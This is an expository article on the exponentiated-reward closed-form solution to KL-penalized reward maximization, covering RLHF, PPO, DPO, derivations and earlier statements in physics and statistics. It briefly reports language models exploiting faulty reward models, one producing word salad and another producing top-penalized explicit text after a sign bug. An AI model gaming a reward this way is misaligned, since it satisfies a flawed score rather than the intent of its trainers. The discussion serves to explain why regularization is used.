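# The closed-form solution to KL-regularized reward maximization, and its history before Direct Preference Optimization

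## Reward, reference policy and KL penalty: the basic setting

KL-regularized reward maximization is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its own behavior. One term of the objective rewards high-scoring outputs, and a second penalizes the system for behaving differently from some starting point. This is the central optimization problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT, and robotics researchers worked on closely related problems years earlier. The exact solution is a one-line formula that was published long before May 2023, when a group based at Stanford inverted it to train language models on human comparisons, a method they named Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

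### Policies, rewards and the objective

A policy $\pi$ gives, for every input $x$, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$. For a robot, $x$ is a state and $y$ is an action, while for a language model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a whole response. A language model is therefore a policy, and generating a response means sampling from it (*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, 2026). The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

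The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores output $y$ for input $x$. Sometimes a program computes it. For example, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human judgments.

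The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution that the trained policy pays a penalty for leaving. In language-model training it is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs of $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Because the average is over outputs of $\pi$, a text that is common under $\pi$ but very rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ adds a large penalty, while a text that $\pi$ has stopped producing adds almost nothing. Papers use different names for this direction. Shah and colleagues call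 it the reverse KL, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls it the forward KL, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name.

The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

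The weight $\beta > 0$ sets the minimum gain in expected reward, per nat (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms), that justifies moving further from the reference. Good values vary widely because they depend on the scale of the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their reward model to unit variance and used $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.03 on two summarization tasks. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore fixed a target divergence, such as 10 nats, and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training.

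### Reasons for the penalty

The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only near its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model without the penalty to continue book excerpts, rewarding continuations that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews rated as positive. The model produced word salad such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", because the classifier's scores were unreliable on text so unlike any review. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same reason for using the penalty, which is to keep the policy's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on.

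A model that stays close to natural language can still behave badly. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which together left the pull toward natural language intact. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the content that labelers had rated lowest.

Another reason for the KL penalty is to preserve diversity. Expected reward alone gives no incentive to spread probability over several good outputs, since always producing the single best one is optimal. The KL term acts as a bonus for entropy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity declines continuously without the penalty. With it, the trained model retains some of the base model's diversity but has lower training accuracy, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if the base model is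 reasonably capable. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out for image generators that, when there is a unique best output, the optimal policy still collapses onto it as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The penalty should also preserve what the model learned in pretraining, its long first stage of training on large amounts of text. According to Shah and colleagues, this was the original reason Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty to sequence models, in work first posted in 2016. Recent evidence that it works this way is suggestive but mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's loss of earlier skills tracks its KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) looked for the same relation across its own models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of only 0.52; larger divergences did not always bring more forgetting. That comparison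 also used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, whose arguments are in the opposite order from the penalty's.

Some developers of reasoning models now leave out the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their argument that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The argument has some merit when a program checks the answers, because there is then no reward model to exploit. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the best run on a code-reasoning task had no penalty. But when training used samples from outdated copies of the policy, a common shortcut in large runs, a suitably implemented penalty stabilized otherwise unstable runs.

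### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this objective in a three-stage training procedure. DPO appeared in that setting, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of a longer sequence of training methods. The standard example of the three-stage procedure is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

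Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The later optimization starts from the resulting model and also uses it as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields pairwise comparisons. A reward model then learns to predict the winner of each pair. People find comparisons easier than absolute grades. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and saw labelers' scales drift as training went on.

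Turning comparisons into rewards takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. People often disagree about which response is better, and the model can represent this disagreement as a probability between 0 and 1. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

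The formula depends only on the difference in rewards. Adding 100 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, and the amount added could vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the reward so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The fact that such shifts don't affect the predicted preferences later made DPO possible.

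In the third stage the policy learns to maximize the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Sampling a text is a series of discrete choices, so one cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the model's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It repeats a short cycle. The current policy generates responses, and each response receives the penalized reward

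$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

whose average is the objective above. A further network, the value function, predicts the reward to expect, and the surplus over that prediction is the advantage. PPO then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also clips the update: once an output's probability has moved in the favored direction by more than a set fraction since the samples were drawn, moving it further brings no gain.

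Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the KL penalty did not fully protect earlier abilities. Performance fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines only by mixing pretraining updates into PPO.

This stage is also hard to implement correctly. Practitioners cannot compute the exact divergence between two distributions over whole texts, so they estimate it from samples, and a good estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues show that the log-ratio gives the correct gradient on average when it is part of the reward, as in the expression above. Differentiating the log-ratio directly on the sampled texts gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty only adds noise.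 A third variant, common in training reasoning models, is stable but biased. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the correct version outperformed this third variant by about 6% in relative terms on tasks like the training task, and by 19% on unrelated ones. Some current training therefore optimizes a slightly different objective from the one that the closed-form solution maximizes.

### The closed-form optimum

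If $\pi$ can be any distribution at all, the objective has exactly one maximizer:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal probability of each output is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$, called the partition function, depends on the input but not on the output.

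Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The probability of the highest-reward response more than triples, but it is still less likely than the second response because its reference probability was low. Its optimal probability is 0.66 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.13 with $\beta = 5$, where the policy stays close to the reference. A response with reference probability zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

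$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible output. Ziegler and colleagues' continuation tasks used texts of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes roughly $10^{113}$ possible outputs. They still wrote down the optimum and used it as a benchmark, estimating its reward by drawing many samples from the reference and reweighting them. PPO was still well short of that benchmark after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate required too much computation.

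In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. They could then fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

### Moving and fixed references

Two versions of the problem recur, and they differ in the choice of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the robotics work of Peters and Schaal (2007) and of Peters, Mülling and Altun (2010), the reference is the policy from the previous iteration, and each iteration improves on that policy without moving far from it. In work on pretrained models, from Jaques and colleagues onward, the reference usually stays fixed.

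With a moving reference, the formula for a single round is the same, but the penalty limits only how fast the policy changes. It no longer limits how far the policy can profitably move from where it started, as it does with a fixed reference. If one solves the problem exactly $k$ times with the same reward and the same $\beta$, moving the reference to the latest policy each time, the exponentials multiply and the final policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(k\,r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the first reference. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty, and with enough rounds the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs.

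PPO-based RLHF uses clipping to keep the policy close to its recent version and a KL term to keep it close to the frozen model. Hybrid methods apply the KL penalty relative to a more recent policy. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) keeps a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) but periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy, because the penalty otherwise came to dominate and progress slowed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the initial policy with the previous iteration's policy as the reference, which is the arrangement used in robotics.

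The history begins with Dayan and Hinton (1997), before either setting was established. Peng and colleagues (2019) and Korbak and colleagues (2022) published their papers after the first RLHF work on large language models and before DPO.

| Date | Work | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Dayan and Hinton | recast reward maximization as repeated fitting to reward-weighted samples |
| 2007 | Peters and Schaal | fit robot policies by regression weighted by transformed rewards |
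| 2010 | Peters, Mülling and Altun | bound the KL divergence of each policy update |
| 2016 | Jaques and colleagues | penalize a sequence model for leaving its pretrained version |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | apply the penalty to language models trained on human comparisons and write out the optimum |
| October 2019 | Peng and colleagues | train neural-network policies by regression weighted by exponentiated advantages |
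| May 2022 | Korbak and colleagues | interpret KL-penalized fine-tuning as Bayesian inference |
| May 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues | invert the formula and fit the policy directly to comparisons |

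## Deriving the exponentiated-reward optimum

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. It gives the best policy, that policy's score, and the exact amount by which any other policy's score falls short. A second derivation, with a Lagrange multiplier, covers the case where the KL divergence has a hard limit instead of a penalty.

### Rewriting the objective

An unrestricted policy can choose its distribution for each input separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one input $x$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the objective at that input. The expected reward and the penalty are both averages over outputs of $\pi$, so they fit under one sum:

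$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

The second step writes the reward as $\beta \log \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and moves it inside the logarithm. The denominator is now almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to $Z(x)$ instead of one. It therefore equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Substituting this and taking $Z(x)$ out of the logarithm gives

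$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. Gibbs' inequality follows from $\log t \le t - 1$, which holds with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = \pi^*/\pi$ and averaging over $\pi$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \le 0$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer, and the maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

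Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this proof in an appendix. They call the result straightforward and credit it to four earlier papers, the oldest of which is by Peters and Schaal (2007).

Any policy $\pi$ scores exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ below the optimum. Many statements of the result give only the maximum and omit this term, but *Information on trajectories* (2026) keeps it, in a version for general measures. The term is useful because a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Maximizing the objective over the policies that the network can represent then means finding the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, a projection onto that family. Korbak et al.'s Bayesian interpretation starts from the same rewriting of the objective.

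### A hard bound on the divergence

Suppose instead that the divergence from the reference may not exceed $\varepsilon$ nats, and that the policy should earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the bound and another, $\lambda$, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

$$L = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\Big(\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \varepsilon\Big) - \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) - 1\Big).$$

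Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0, \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every output, so it has to be $1/Z(x)$ for the probabilities to sum to one. This gives the exponentiated-reward optimum again. The stationary point is a maximum because expected reward is linear in $\pi$ and the KL divergence is convex.

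The difference is that $\beta$ is now an unknown. It takes whatever value makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ equal to $\varepsilon$. The divergence rises steadily as $\beta$ falls, so at most one value fits, and one can find it by minimizing the dual function

$$g(\beta) = \beta\varepsilon + \beta \log Z(x),$$

whose derivative is $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Relative entropy policy search, the 2010 method of Peters, Mülling and Altun, sets its multiplier by minimizing a dual of this kind. With many inputs, a single bound on the average divergence produces one $\beta$ for all of them, while a separate bound for each input produces a separate $\beta$ for each.

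The two versions produce the same set of policies but respond differently when the reward is rescaled. Doubling every reward at fixed $\beta$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference. Under a fixed bound, doubling the rewards doubles the multiplier and leaves the policy unchanged. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold their language models near a target divergence in effect searches roughly for this multiplier during training.

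### A worked example and the properties of the optimum

Suppose three possible responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentiated rewards are $1$, $e$ and $e^2$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z = 2.793$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. The table also shows the results for $\beta = 0.25$, where $Z = 613.1$, and for the two limits.

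| | $\beta \to \infty$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of response with reward 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Probability of response with reward 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Probability of response with reward 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.972 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 0.7 | 1.350 | 1.972 | 2 |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.323 | 1.468 | 1.609 |
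| Optimal value, $\beta \log Z$ | 0.7 | 1.027 | 1.605 | 2 |

At $\beta = 1$ the optimal value is $1.350 - 0.323 = 1.027$, which agrees with $\log 2.793$. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.7. The greedy policy, which always gives the best response, has a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 5 = 1.609$, so it scores 0.391, which is worse than the reference. At $\beta = 0.25$ the greedy policy scores 1.598, almost as much as the optimum.

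Comparing two outputs removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

One extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by 54.6 when $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so the policy collapses onto the highest-reward output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse comes from the objective itself and would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that perfectly captured human preferences. As $\beta$ grows, the factor approaches one and the optimum approaches the reference.

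An output with reference probability zero also has probability zero under $\pi^*$, since giving it any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. Language models assign almost every text some positive probability, so for them the penalty discourages unlikely texts but rarely rules them out. Suppose a strange text has reference probability $10^{-20}$ and an ordinary text has a probability close to one. The two become equally likely under $\pi^*$ when the strange text's reward is higher by $\beta \log 10^{20}$, or about $46\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is a difference of 4.6, which a faulty reward model might well produce.

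Adding any function $f(x)$ of the input alone to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies both the exponentiated rewards and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and these factors cancel. The optimal value changes by $f(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove the policy's invariance as a lemma. Adding $f(x)$ also leaves the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine $f(x)$, but the optimal policy does not depend on it.

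The formula requires $Z(x)$ to be finite, which it always is when the reward is bounded. If actions are continuous and the reward is unbounded, $Z(x)$ can be infinite. For example, if the reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward is $y^2$, then $Z$ is infinite whenever $\beta \le 2$. The objective then has no maximum, because a policy can keep raising its expected reward by more than the KL penalty increases.

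### From whole texts to single tokens

For language models, the intractable sum in $Z(x)$ is only part of the difficulty. Given two finished texts and their rewards, we can compute their relative probability under $\pi^*$ from the odds formula without $Z(x)$, but it is harder to generate texts with the probabilities that $\pi^*$ assigns them.

One exact method, rejection sampling, draws a text from the reference, keeps it with probability $\exp((r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise starts again. The accepted texts follow $\pi^*$ exactly. The average number of draws per accepted text is $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)/Z(x)$, which in the three-response example is 2.6 for $\beta = 1$ and 4.9 for $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this average approaches one over the total reference probability of the highest-reward outputs. If the reference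 produces such an output once in a billion draws, the method needs about a billion draws per accepted text when $\beta$ is close to zero.

A language model avoids such waste by choosing one token at a time, so the useful form of the optimum would be a rule for the next token. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a text and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Define the soft value of a partial text as

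$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t}) \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where the sum runs over every way of finishing it. For a complete text the soft value is just the reward. For an empty one it is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The probability that $\pi^*$ gives to a partial text is the total probability of all the complete texts that begin with it. Adding up the closed-form expression over those texts gives

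$$\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(V(x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big).$$

Dividing this by the same expression for $y_{<t}$ cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{V(x,y_{\le t}) - V(x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\right)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each token's reference probability rises or falls according to how much the token changes the soft value. Multiplying these factors along a whole text cancels every intermediate value and recovers the original formula. The next-token probabilities must also sum to one, which gives a recursion that runs backward from the end of the text:

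$$V(x,y_{<t}) = \beta \log \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\big(V(x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big).$$

So choosing each token is a smaller version of the original problem, with the soft value in place of the reward. This removes the global constant $Z(x)$, but each step now requires summing over all continuations, and there are about as many of these as there are complete texts.

The soft value can be much higher than the average reward that the reference would go on to earn. Suppose that the responses with rewards 0 and 2 both begin with token A, and the response with reward 1 begins with token B. The reference starts with A 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.571 after A and 1 after B, so with $\beta = 0.25$ a rule based on averages would reduce the probability of A to 30%. But the soft value of A is 1.687, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the continuation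 with reward 2, and the optimal policy chooses A 97% of the time. It can favor A because it will also choose well at the second token.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the token-level form, with steps in place of tokens, to steer language models that can be sampled from but not retrained. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and at intervals copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Each partial attempt is weighted by its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference. This ratio depends only on soft values and rewards. If the soft values are correct, the distribution of attempts approaches $\pi^*$ as the number of attempts grows. Computing those values would take many simulations from every step, so the method uses a second network trained to predict them.

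Their training target was the future reward of a single run, which estimates the ordinary average rather than the soft value. They accepted this bias, and in their comparison the target performed well against one that kept the exponential but required more computation. The method outperformed prompting alone on web shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. With enough parallel attempts, it also outperformed models trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The bias should hurt most when $\beta$ is small and a path that usually ends badly occasionally ends very well.

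### Earlier statements in physics, probability, statistics and decision theory

In physics this result is the Gibbs variational principle. In the canonical distribution, the probability $p$ of a system's state is proportional to $\exp(-\text{energy}/\text{temperature})$. Josiah Willard Gibbs proved in *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902) that no other distribution has as low an average of $\log p + \text{energy}/\text{temperature}$. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) cites Theorem III of the book's eleventh chapter for the principle. If the energy is $-r$ and the temperature is $\beta$, minimizing Gibbs's average is equivalent to the KL-penalized problem with a uniform reference. Setting the energy to $-r - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers any other reference, so for a finite set of outputs the closed-form optimum is a corollary of Gibbs's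 theorem.

The optimal value also corresponds to minimum free energy in physics. Free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy, and its minimum is $-\beta \log Z$, as *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) explains. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes the modern, general version of this result as essentially Gibbs's principle in abstract terms, and dates rigorous treatments back at least to Solomon Kullback's work in information theory and Ivan Sanov's on the probabilities of rare events.

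Mathematicians often name the formula after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), for example, cites their 1975 work for

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f(y)}\big] = \sup_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\},$$

which is the identity above with $f = r/\beta$. The problem that Donsker and Varadhan (1975), in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*, set out to solve was harder. A Markov process is a random process whose next move depends only on its present state. Let it collect reward at a rate that depends on where it is. The question is how fast the expected exponential of the total reward grows over a long time. In the form that Fleming and Sheu give, the growth rate is

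$$\sup_\mu \Big\{\int f \, d\mu - I(\mu)\Big\},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of time spent in each state and $I(\mu)$ measures how quickly the probability of such a pattern shrinks as time passes. When the process is just a series of independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the cost $I(\mu)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the growth rate is $\log Z$, which brings back the simple formula.

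*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* credits the simple formula to Gibbs and credits Donsker and Varadhan with its converse, which expresses the divergence as a maximum over functions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sup_f \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f(y)}]\big\}.$$

Up to an added constant, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ attains this maximum. DPO treats $\beta$ times this log-ratio as a reward. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, a work of mathematical physics, states the two formulas as a dual pair.

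In statistics, the same algebra yields Bayes's theorem. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated inference as a process that takes in a prior distribution for an unknown quantity and the likelihood of the data, and puts out a new distribution $q$ for that quantity and the overall probability of the data. He measured the information in each input and output as an average log-density under $q$, and looked for the $q$ that minimizes output information minus input information. The minimizer is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is zero, so by this measure Bayes's rule neither loses nor adds information. In the notation used here, the prior is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the log-likelihood is $r$, $\beta$ is 1 and the probability of the data is $Z$. Zellner's criterion is then $\log Z - J(q)$, which equals the divergence from $q$ to the posterior.

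Zellner used a Lagrange multiplier. In a comment printed with the article, Kullback observed that the derivation was unnecessary because the criterion is a KL divergence, so the result is immediate. Zellner replied that he had chosen the longer proof because it extends to other problems, such as giving the prior and the likelihood different weights or limiting how far the output may diverge from the prior. Weighting the log-likelihood by $1/\beta$ gives the optimum for a general $\beta$, and limiting the divergence from the prior gives the hard-bound problem.

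Commentators disputed the claim of optimality but not the mathematics. José Bernardo doubted that an average log-likelihood measures information about anything, and wrote that the argument was only as strong as the case for the criterion. In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) similarly argue that the posterior is the unique answer because of the measure Zellner chose, not because of anything intrinsic to processing information. Likewise, the exponential in the optimal policy $\pi^*$ comes from choosing KL as the penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, which averages squared relative changes in probability, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a linear function of the reward, with negative values set to zero.

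Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, tried to justify the penalty itself. Their example is an antelope that must pick an escape route before it can compare them all. They assumed that the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to a narrower one depends only on the conditional probability, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable events. They showed that the cost must be proportional to the negative log probability. A decision-maker who starts from habitual behavior $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and weighs expected utility against this cost is solving the KL-penalized problem, and therefore chooses according to $\pi^*$.

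Ortega and Braun's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value describes a decision-maker with ample resources, who simply maximizes utility. They call the optimal value, $\beta \log Z$ in the present notation, a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed payoff worth as much as the uncertain choice. They also let their parameter go negative, which models someone who expects the environment to be hostile. By their own account, they borrowed most of the mathematics from statistical physics. They claimed none of it as new, and their contribution was the axioms and the interpretation. *InFlow* (2026), a method for planning seasonal energy storage, applies the identity to both the choice of controls and uncertainty about how the system will evolve.

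## Relative entropy policy search: improving a policy under a bound on change

A robot that learns by trial and error has to decide how far to trust its latest data. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) introduced REPS, a method that solves the hard-bound version of the problem. It finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the robot's behavior within a fixed KL divergence (also called relative entropy) of the behavior in the data. The derivation for a single input is not enough here, because a robot's action also affects which states it faces next.

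### Lost information and the natural gradient

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, an objective that doesn't refer to the data. If a robot has tried three actions in some state and all three were bad, a policy chosen only for its reward on this data will avoid that state, so the robot never finds out whether a fourth action was good. Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters (2017) also point out in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* that a learner keeps its recent samples in memory, but what it learned from older samples is preserved mainly in the current policy. An update that fits the new samples better can erase that older knowledge.

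Small steps reduce both risks, but they require a way to measure a step's size. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, and the simplest ones limit the length of the change in $\theta$. But changes of the same length can alter the policy by very different amounts. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) instead measures the step with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to each parameter. The resulting update direction is called the natural gradient. In a two-state example from the paper, the natural gradient reached the optimum about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient, which got stuck on a plateau because the policy almost stopped visiting the better state.

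Kakade's paper already contains an exponential update. If the policy has the form $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$ for some features $\phi$, a natural-gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies each old probability by $\exp(\alpha f(x,y))$ and renormalizes. The function $f$ is a fitted linear estimate of the action's long-term value, and $1/\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$. Kakade used this update to prove that a large enough step leads to the greedy policy.

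Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a similar rule from the probabilities of whole paths through the states. Peters and colleagues credit them with the insight behind REPS, that Kakade's measure approximates a KL divergence. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The approximation fails for large steps, so REPS bounds the divergence itself. This also lets REPS learn from data collected by a different policy.

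Peters (2007) outlined the method three years earlier in a technical report also called *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. In the abstract, he calls it "a cute idea" that is related to natural-gradient methods but yields "one shot solutions", and he leaves applications to future work. Peters and colleagues (2011) later added a Bayesian motivation for the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss*.

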